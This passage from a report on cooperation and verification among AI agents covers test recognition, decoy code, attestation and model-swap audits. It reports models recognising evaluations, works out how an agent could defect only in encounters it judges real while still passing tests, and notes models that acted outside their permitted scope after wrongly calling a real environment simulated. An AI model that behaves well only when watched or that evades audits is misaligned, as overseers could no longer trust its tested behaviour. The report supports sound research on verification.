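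| Caution ($\alpha$) | Belief based on behavior | Belief based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the population simulations were repeated with partial access, outcomes changed abruptly at each threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behavior, every population ended in mutual defection at an access level of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. In a few narrow ranges below the thresholds, populations kept cycling and reached mutual cooperation only about 20 percent of the time.

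These numbers are of little use for estimating how much access real agents would need. Each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so every switch is at least slightly detectable once access is above zero. If every program had a defecting twin that produced the same belief, cooperation would again be impossible. The results also assume one answer to the open question of how short a proof that a search fails can be. Under the other answer, full cooperation still occurs at high access levels, but more cautious programs also cooperate at some low levels and stop cooperating in between.

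### When one number is enough

Very little information can support cooperation if it reflects how the agents make the decision at hand. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study programs that receive only one number, a noisy measure of how differently the two programs make that decision.

In the main example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than the threshold. That number is the distance between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, with different noise for each player.

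If both players submit a threshold of 1, neither ever sees a number above 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect sometimes. The thresholds are now 0.1 apart, which adds 0.1 to the number each player sees. Player 1 cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 percent of the time. Player 2 cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10 percent of the time. In this game, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 point and lowers the other's by 3. Player 1 therefore gains an average of 0.2 points from its own defections and loses 0.3 from player 2's, so it averages 2.9 points instead of 3.

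This equilibrium depends on the payoffs. If a successful betrayal were worth 5 points instead of 4, lowering the threshold to 0.9 would earn player 1 an average of 3.08, so the players could no longer sustain full cooperation in this way. How much they can cooperate also depends on the noise. Oesterheld and colleagues analyze a version in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 points and a successful betrayal is worth 3. If the noise follows a bell curve, their result implies that players using such thresholds can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

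A folk theorem shows that for any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure by itself, some measure of difference between the players' programs makes that outcome an equilibrium. But the proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both players submit exactly the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, which is much like CliqueBot's comparison of texts.

More natural measures rule out lopsided bargains. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets three conditions:

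- It treats the two players alike.
- No program looks more similar to a given program than an exact copy does.
- A large difference reveals nothing about what a player will do.

The game itself must be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the example of the two charitable funds.

Finding these equilibria by trial and error is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. In all 26 runs where the networks started from random weights and took turns improving against each other, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. The networks then settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these runs. The average score over all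 28 was about −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

An agent that relies on similarity needs a measure of how the other agent will make the decision at hand. The coin-toss scores that influenced some of the language models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments did not measure this. In the neural network experiments, the measure compared the two networks' outputs on a sample of inputs. A trusted third party could make this comparison without examining the inside of either network, but the sample would have to represent the real encounter.

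### Tests that an agent can recognize

Black-box testing means observing how an agent responds to inputs without looking inside it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can change its behavior on every input outside the test set without affecting the results. Testing can therefore deter betrayal only if the agent can't tell a test from the real encounter. An undetectable backdoor is an extreme example of such a change, but an agent may not need a secret trigger if it can notice that a situation looks artificial.

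Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to classify 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which used different records, the highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

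A rough calculation shows how an agent could use this ability in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a model rates how real each encounter seems, and its ratings of tests and of real encounters follow two bell curves of equal width. A model with a score of 0.89 could then recognize 28 percent of real encounters while mistaking 1 percent of tests for real ones. An agent that defects only when it thinks an encounter is real would pass ten independent tests in a row about 90 percent of the time. If its partner cooperates after ten passes and defects otherwise, the agent averages about 3.24 points in the real encounter, compared with 3 for always cooperating.

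More tests help deter defection. With 100 tests, the same policy would average only about 1.5 points. The agent could respond by defecting only when it is more certain, but then it would rarely defect.

This calculation assumes that the agent looks for signs of a test unprompted. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard the models' scores as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves. They also assume that the models answered honestly.

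Other researchers check whether models mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for scheming in 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. The evaluation company Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At Astra's maximum effort, the rate was 50.6 percent.

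These rates miss anything a model notices without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that for all six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, scoring above 0.7. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 is sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

### What this does to simulation as evidence

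An agent's good behavior in a test it has recognized is weak evidence of what it will do when the stakes are real. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model recognized tests so often and Apollo had little time to test it. In 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, explaining that the model had shown many clear signs of recognizing all three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

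Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had only modest effects on its behavior so far. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its behavior in ways that matter for safety. Most of these models had less reason to behave differently in tests than an agent that profits from betrayal would.

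Copying real situations can make tests harder to recognize. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra continue from there while a language model imitated the tools. Another model then saw the original and the copy side by side and had to say which was real. It mistook the copy for the original 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the copies, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76 percent.

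In these copies, Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned being tested, the difference was about 57 percent. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behavior, though unstated awareness still might.

An agent that simulates its partner could avoid the problem by giving the copy exactly the input the partner will receive, so that nothing in the input shows the copy it is being simulated. As with backdoors, the agent would have to know the whole input in advance, which is realistic for one short exchange but not for weeks of work on a joint project.

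Agents can also mistake reality for a test. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks, notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. In recursive joint simulation, an agent has a reason to cooperate because it may be simulated. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation where nothing matters has no such reason, and might defect in a real encounter.

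## Would an AI agent want to be readable?

In a program game, players see each other's programs and can't hide their own. In other settings, an agent or its owner can usually choose how much to reveal, and being easy to predict has disadvantages as well as benefits.

### What a readable agent can lose

An agent gains nothing from openness in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, a player that can simulate its opponent's next move wins every round. Kovařík and colleagues, who devised the 2023 trust game between Alice and Bobble, prove that in a zero-sum game the option to simulate an opponent never hurts the player who has it and never helps the opponent.

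Agents that want to cooperate may need secrets too. In another example from the same paper, two players can found a startup that earns each of them 100 points. The second player then puts its share in an account and picks a four-letter password, which the first player can try to guess. A correct guess raises the first player's payoff to 200 and leaves the second with −10. A wrong guess sends the first player to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so guessing blindly isn't worth the risk, and both players keep their 100 points. But if the first player can easily simulate the second, it can learn the password and steal the money. The second player expects this and turns down the startup, so both would prefer simulation to be too difficult to be worth using.

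A readable agent also reveals the worst deal it would accept. If an AI agent is buying a machine for an owner who would pay up to $900, a seller that can read this limit and set the price will charge $900, leaving the owner no better off than without the machine.

Revealing a little can still help the buyer. Suppose buyers' limits range evenly from $0 to $1,000 and the machine costs the seller nothing. A seller that knows only this earns most by charging $500, and half the buyers don't buy. Now suppose buyers can prove that their limit is at most $500. The seller charges those buyers $250 and everyone else $500 as before. Buyers with limits between $250 and $500 now buy the machine, and the seller earns more as well. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, prove that voluntary disclosure can support a wide range of such outcomes in equilibrium. Some of them are bad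 for the side that discloses. In their insurance example, customers can end up worse off than if they couldn't disclose anything. A similar worry led the US Congress in 2008 to bar health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results.

A buyer that shows its whole program can't stop at "at most $500", because the seller will also see the exact limit.

### Agents that randomize

In the 2023 trust game, simulation reveals exactly what the other agent will do. But language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a reader that has the weights but not the random seed learns only how likely each choice is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this uncertainty can destroy the trust that simulation was meant to create.

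In their main example, Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. If she walks away, neither gains nor loses anything. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn the probability $c$ that it will cooperate.

If the robot cooperates at rate $c$, trusting it earns Alice an average of $20c - 100(1-c)$ thousand dollars. This is at least zero when $c$ is at least 100/120, or 83.3 percent, so Bob has no reason to submit a more cooperative robot. A robot at this level earns Bob about $33,300 on average when Alice trusts it, compared with $20,000 for one that always cooperates. Alice would need a cooperation rate of 85 percent to recover her $2,000, but she has already spent the money by the time she sees the result, so she will still trust a robot at 83.3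 percent.

Alice can foresee that she would be paying $2,000 to find a robot that earns her nothing on average, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then does best with a robot that always defects, and Alice walks away, just as she would if simulation were impossible. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that learning only the odds can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides if the simulated agent sees the other's move before choosing its own.

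Trust can return if Alice has a safer way to deal with the robot. For example, she might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks. The table shows each side's gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

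Alice now prefers full trust to partial trust only if

$$20c - 100(1-c) \geq 10c - 25(1-c),$$

which means that $c$ must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. With full trust, a robot at this level earns Bob about $29,400. If he makes it slightly less cooperative, Alice switches to partial trust and his earnings fall to about $11,800. He therefore stops at 88.2 percent, which leaves Alice an average gain of about $5,900 before the cost of simulating.

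If Bob always submitted this robot, Alice could skip the simulation and trust it partially, which earns her the same $5,900. But if she never simulated, Bob would do better with a robot that always defects. In equilibrium, Bob submits the always-defecting robot 8 percent of the time. Alice simulates 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts the robot partially. She gains about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200.

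This works only if the robot can't tell how far Alice trusts it. Partial trust must also offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. If Alice lent half as much money, her possible gains and losses would both halve, so the cutoff would stay at 83.3 percent and trust would collapse again.

Randomness does help an agent keep secrets. In the startup example, a reader that learns only the odds can't predict a randomly generated password, so the second player can safely accept the deal.

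Bob can also influence the cost of simulating his robot. If he wants to earn Alice's trust, he might make the robot easier to understand or pay part of the cost. If he wants to exploit her, he might obscure its design. Language models told to mislead an opponent have similarly planned decoys in their code. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that Bob could ever make simulation free. Even if he paid Alice to simulate the robot, she would be tempted to do it carelessly and keep some of the money.

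### Why silence can count against an agent

Agents that can prove good things about themselves have a reason to do so, which makes the others look worse. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes any missing fact is very unfavorable. The salesman's best policy is then to reveal everything. Grossman published a similar argument the same year, and economists call the process unraveling.

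Suppose there are five equally common kinds of AI agent, which keep their agreements 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the time. Partners offer an agent a deal worth one point for each percent of its agreements they expect it to keep. If every agent hides its code, partners expect the average, and each agent gets 50 points. The 90 and 70 percent agents can do better by showing their code, so they show it. The remaining agents average 30 percent, so the 50 percent agents show theirs too. That lowers the average to 20 percent, and the 30 percent agents follow. Partners then know that an agent that still hides its code keeps its agreements only 10 percent of the time.

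In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent running DupocBot has a similar reason to publish its program. Another DupocBot will defect against an opponent it can't analyze, so publishing can raise both agents' payoffs from 1 point to 3. But an agent that always cooperates gains nothing by proving this to PrudentBot, which will exploit it. To get PrudentBot to cooperate, an agent has to show that its own cooperation depends on what its partner does.

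### When agents can safely stay silent

Unraveling can stop partway if disclosure carries a penalty. Suppose an agent loses 15 points by showing its code. The 90, 70 and 50 percent agents still gain by showing theirs. A 30 percent agent stays silent, because showing its code would leave it with 15 points, while silence earns it 20, the average of the two remaining kinds.

Observers also learn less from silence if some agents can't prove anything. Suppose disclosure is free, but half the agents of each kind run on neural networks that nobody can verify. Agents that keep their agreements only 30 or 10 percent of the time can now stay silent and be mistaken for unverifiable ones, even if they could show their code. Silent agents keep their agreements about 41 percent of the time on average, so those two kinds do better by staying silent than by revealing the truth. Agents that run on current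 neural networks will often have this excuse. Ali and colleagues add that unraveling can also fail if the audience naively doesn't treat silence as a bad sign.

Test results can be misleading if an owner publishes only the good ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and choose which results to reveal. This freedom can leave the sender worse off in every equilibrium than if everyone knew there were no hidden tests. That happens if the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender would benefit from selective reporting after its ideal test. An honest owner would therefore want a way to prove that it hadn't left any results out.

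### Opening up only to those who commit

Sometimes an agent can't prove that it is trustworthy without exposing a weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory worth 1 point. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong.

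Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A weak country 2 will accept a share of 0.2, while a strong one will accept no less than 0.6. If country 1 thinks the chance that the army is strong is below two-thirds, it does best to offer 0.2 and risk a war. A strong country 2 will refuse that offer and fight, which yields an average of 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for country 1.

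Inspectors could confirm the army's strength and prevent the war. But they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could use for a sneak attack. If that attack would reduce country 2's payoff by another 0.2, a strong country 2 would end up with 0.4 after letting the inspectors in, so it keeps them out and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 to a strong country 2 and not to attack the weak point. Country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, so each does 0.1 better than in a war. A weak country 2 can't pass itself off as strong, because the inspectors would find out.

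If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it would not need conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that AI systems may not have this option if openness means sharing all the weights of a network with no cleanly separated parts.

More generally, each player can submit a device that examines the other players' devices. The device reveals private information only to players who submitted the agreed devices, and it punishes anyone who submitted a different one. Such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least what it could expect if the others punished it.

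These devices have the same weakness as CliqueBot, since they don't recognize a different device that would behave in the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt grounded FairBot, which usually simulates its opponent but sometimes cooperates without simulating it. Their version usually checks what the others would reveal and do before it reveals anything itself. To end the regress, it occasionally reveals its information without checking. A cheat can sometimes get the information this way, and a leaked secret could do much more harm than losing the few points that grounded FairBot risks.

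The method also requires country 2 to verify country 1's promise before admitting anyone. Agents can keep facts such as a weak point private, but they still have to show how they will respond to each other.

### Being read as a way to commit

An agent may want others to read it because they can then believe its commitments. Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an example in which being simulated benefits a player at the simulator's expense. The table lists the simulator's points first.

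| | Partner chooses left | Partner chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the partner chooses left, because it earns 1 point more than right whatever the simulator does. The simulator expects this and chooses down, so it gets 2 points and the partner gets 1. If simulation is free, there is also an equilibrium in which the partner chooses right. The simulator sees this and does best by choosing up, so the partner gets 2 points and the simulator gets 1. If someone pays the simulator to look, only this outcome remains. The simulator would therefore prefer not to be able to simulate.

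The game of chicken works similarly. With Hutter's payoffs, if one driver can show it will go straight, the other gets 0 points for swerving or −30 for crashing. The other driver therefore swerves, and the committed driver gets 40.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side's commitment has to depend on the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that this requires agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

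### The race to commit first

If other agents will adapt to a commitment they can read, an agent benefits by committing before it adapts to theirs. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences are both "bullies", who threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", who give in to credible threats. The agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the others do. "First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which need not match clock time.

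The danger is that agents will commit before they know enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. They use different formulas for a fair split, so a demand that one considers reasonable looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Both would have benefited from learning more before committing, but each feared the other would commit first.

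Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could more easily make drastic commitments, by changing their code, and convince others that the commitments are real.

An agent can make unfair demands unprofitable without always rejecting them. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one of them considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, the first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns less than $5 on average, however early the other agent committed to it. If the other agent sincerely believes that $6 is fair, they will fail to reach a deal only about one time in six. But this policy deters only agents that take it into account. An agent that committed to demanding $6 before learning about the policy will still demand it, and the rejections will leave both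 agents with less money on average.

Another defense is to refuse to read other agents. In chicken, a driver gains no advantage from throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see that it's gone. But if one driver has already thrown it away, the two may crash. An agent that refuses to read others also can't cooperate conditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A third approach is to make conflict less destructive. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes agents that agree to do this but to bargain as if conflict were just as destructive as before. For example, they might agree to draw lots wherever they would have fought, each keeping the odds of winning it would have had in the fight. Both would avoid the losses from fighting without having to agree on what is fair. Each would still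 need some assurance that the other wasn't bargaining more aggressively because conflict had become less destructive.

### Can open and opaque agents coexist?

Open and opaque agents are more likely to coexist if openness becomes less valuable as it spreads. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows a related pattern among parties who can inform the same audience. Under some conditions, disclosure by others makes a party less inclined to disclose if disclosing is burdensome, but more inclined if concealing is burdensome. The result doesn't cover whole populations of agents, but simple calculations show how the same distinction could matter there.

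In the Prisoner's Dilemma, openness can become more valuable as it spreads. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each agent 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. Open agents cooperate with each other and defect against anyone they can't read, while opaque agents always defect. An open agent also loses 0.5 points per encounter for being open. If a share $x$ of the population is open, open agents average $1 + 2x - 0.5$ points and opaque agents average 1, so open agents do better only if $x$ is above 25 percent. If more successful types spread, the population moves toward all open or all opaque, depending on which side of 25 percent it starts.

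In the game of chicken, visible commitments become less valuable as they spread. Suppose some drivers openly commit to going straight, while the rest keep their plans to themselves and always swerve. In Hutter's version, two drivers who both swerve get 30 points each. If a share $h$ of drivers is committed, those drivers average $40(1-h) - 30h$ points and the others average $30(1-h)$. The averages are equal when $h$ is 25 percent. Committed drivers score higher than the others below that share and lower above it, so the mixture is stable. Everyone then averages 22.5 points, compared with 30 if nobody committed.

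A mixture of open and opaque agents can also be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma if some agents lose more by being open than others. Suppose 60 percent of agents lose 0.5 points per encounter by being open, and the other 40 percent lose 2.5 because they have secrets that a reader could steal. Openness gains an agent at most 2 points per encounter, so those with secrets stay opaque. If all the others are open, each gains 1.2 points from openness and loses 0.5, so they stay open. They average 1.7 points per encounter, while the agents with secrets average 1.

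## How could an agent know that the system it inspected is the one that acts?

In a program game, the computer that lets players read each other's programs also runs them. Elsewhere, an agent that shows a partner its code is making three separate claims:

- This is my code.
- This code is running now.
- This code will still be in charge when I act.

A company could show the program it wrote for its agent while its servers run an altered version. Or it could run the right program during the inspection and replace it an hour later.

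Suppose player 1 submits DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Player 2 shows player 1 a copy of DupocBot but runs a program that always defects. Player 1's program proves that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates, and player 1 gets 0 points while player 2 gets 5. Other designs are no safer if the decoy is a copy of the program player 1 submits. CliqueBot would find that the two texts match, and grounded FairBot would simulate the decoy and find that it cooperates. A more capable reader wouldn't help, because player 1 already understands the decoy perfectly.

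If both players can use decoys that the other can't detect, they are back to mutual defection. But a check can deter decoys without catching every one. Suppose player 1 catches a decoy with probability $d$ and defects after catching one. Player 2 then averages $5(1-d) + d$ points with a decoy, compared with 3 for honesty, so the check deters decoys if it catches at least half of them. False alarms increase the share it has to catch. If the check wrongly flags honest programs 10 percent of the time, and both players then defect, an honest player averages only 2.8 points and the check has to catch at least 55 percent of decoys.

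### Signed statements from hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer. The hardware isolates it, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what runs inside. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about which software it is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps:

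1. The enclave loads a program, and the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program receives an input and produces an answer.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the input and answer.
4. The other side computes the hash of the published program for itself, compares the two, and checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider.

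Jin and colleagues used this to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular public safety filter. The check caught every simulated attack, whether the attacker changed the filter's code, the signed document or the answer. Responses took about a third longer on average. Signing took a tenth of a second and checking five milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, mainly because the enclave needed more memory.

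A whole language model can also run this way with little loss of speed. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor.

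Attestation covers only what the hardware measured, which in Jin and colleagues' system was the filter and the program around it. The developer's agent stayed private, entered the enclave later and was not included in the hash. Its language model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, so the enclave could show that the program had called GPT-5.1's service but not what that service ran. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could also study the public filter and find ways around it, so a valid proof does not guarantee safety.

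A partner would want the hash to cover more than the base model. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Omega that measures the base model, any add-on weights and the tools before they can affect the agent. The agent includes this combined fingerprint in its messages, and other agents check it before agreeing to work together. An ordinary digital identity is much weaker evidence because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

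### When the owner attacks the chip

Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published two related attacks that extract these keys from Intel systems. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the second, which works on current server memory. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers could work out the secret key by matching these patterns while the machine signed a single attestation.

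Anyone who has the key can sign a false statement about any program. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run work on an unprotected chip while appearing to use a protected one. A software update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to withstand this kind of physical attack.

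That exclusion matters here because two rival agents would normally run on machines that their owners control, and each owner has the access, time and motive to forge an attestation. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

Both sides could instead rent machines in a data center that neither controls. The cloud company would have the same role as Cecile, who ran Alice's and Bob's donation programs because both trusted her. But the attestation would have to show where the machine is. The review found that attestations from Google's standard protected machines confirmed the chip and the firmware but not the location, so the engineer could have run Google's published firmware in a basement and produced an attestation that looked the same. Amazon's attestations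 identify Amazon as the operator, but they require trusting Amazon completely. Intel has published a standard that would let any data center sign for the machines it holds, though the tools for it weren't available when the review appeared.

Nvidia's protected mode may also have flaws that nobody has found yet. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the mode, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

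### Proving that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced an answer without requiring trust in any chip. The agent's owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. When the model answers, the owner computes a proof that these weights produce this answer from this input, and the partner checks the proof against the commitment. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by layer, so that many computers can prove different parts of the network at once, and each layer's proof takes only a few kilobytes.

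Producing the proofs is slow. For a 16-token text on an ordinary processor, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, which has about 774 million. Specialized methods are much faster. For a 512-token text, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which uses such proofs to verify training, reports 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, though the setups differ.

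Longer answers take longer to prove. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply one token at a time with zkLLM would take about 18 days. An agent that immediately answers "cooperate" or "defect" would need a proof for only one token, but an agent that reasons first would also need proofs for the tokens in its reasoning.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the calculation. The owner commits to a record of every number the network computed. The partner picks one output at random and checks that it follows from the numbers feeding into it, then does the same for one of those numbers, and so on back to the input. In experiments, this check always exposed a model that behaved very differently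 from the promised one, and several attempts to forge a convincing record failed.

The faster method gives a weaker guarantee. It detects models whose behavior differs substantially from the inspected one's, so it might miss a copy altered to betray only in rare cases. It also reveals some of the network's internal numbers. Anchuri and colleagues describe another method for cases where two servers give conflicting answers and at least one is honest. This method repeatedly narrows down the disputed part of the calculation. If each round halves that part, finding the disputed step among a billion takes about 30 rounds.

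A company could completely prove that its model answered "cooperate" and still defect, because the proof covers only the model's answer. The proof guarantees cooperation only if the answer is itself the action, such as a signed payment, or if something forces the company to act on it.

### Running the outputs again

A partner that has the weights can check answers by running the model again, but two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding. To handle this, Karvonen and colleagues have both sides use the same random seed. The checker feeds the whole reply through its own copy of the model and sees which token that copy would have produced at each point. Over 98 percent of tokens match when both sides are honest. Where they don't, the checker measures how close its copy came to producing the same token, since rounding usually changes only close choices.

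The method could reliably detect from 300 tokens of output when a provider had compressed the weights to save money. It needed that many because a slightly altered model usually produces the same tokens as the original, so a single token is weak evidence of which model produced it. This is a problem if the decision to cooperate is a single word.

Checking a model's internal numbers takes fewer tokens, as few as two for the same kind of compression, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. An owner could write a reply by hand, feed it through the genuine model and record the internal numbers, and that record would pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues note that such a record shows only that the model could have processed the text.

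If both sides use software that gives exactly the same result every time, they only need to check whether their results are equal, which is how *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes. Agents that use outside information are harder to check, because a price or a web page may change before the second run. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes recording that information and reusing it in the second run. If results still vary, its method compares several new runs with the original, because one new run isn't enough to tell whether a difference is due to lying or normal variation, though two honest checkers can still reach different verdicts on a close case.

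Checks like these come after the agent has acted, so they deter betrayal only if the cheat can still be penalized. Suppose each player leaves a deposit worth 25 points with a third party, which re-runs one encounter in ten and always recognizes a swapped program. A player who uses a decoy then gains 2 points but forfeits 2.5 on average. This deters cheating, but it requires the outside enforcer that the hopeful argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

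### Testing for a swapped model

Customers who buy access to a language model face a similar problem, because the provider might secretly substitute a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the auditor's task as deciding, with few false alarms, whether a service's answers come from the advertised model, even if the provider takes countermeasures.

*API-TAIL* (2026) checks whether a provider is running the advertised model, using only the text of the replies and the auditor's own copy of that model. The auditor sends 200 prompts and calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the replies somewhat more or less surprising, so the auditor first adjusts for this. The auditor then counts the replies that still look very unusual and compares that count with what honest settings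 produce. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one chip.

Across 26 services that appeared to be honest, the test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. When a different model wrote one reply in ten, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. But in one setup, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, the test never detected the substitution when the substitute wrote one reply in ten, and detected it only 7 percent of the time when it wrote one in four.

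An agent that plans one betrayal is harder to catch than a provider that swaps models to save money. If the agent swaps models once in 200 exchanges, the substitute writes 0.5 percent of the replies, far below the 5 percent that was the lowest rate in the tests. The agent could also recognize an audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary use, because a provider might send suspicious ones to the genuine model.

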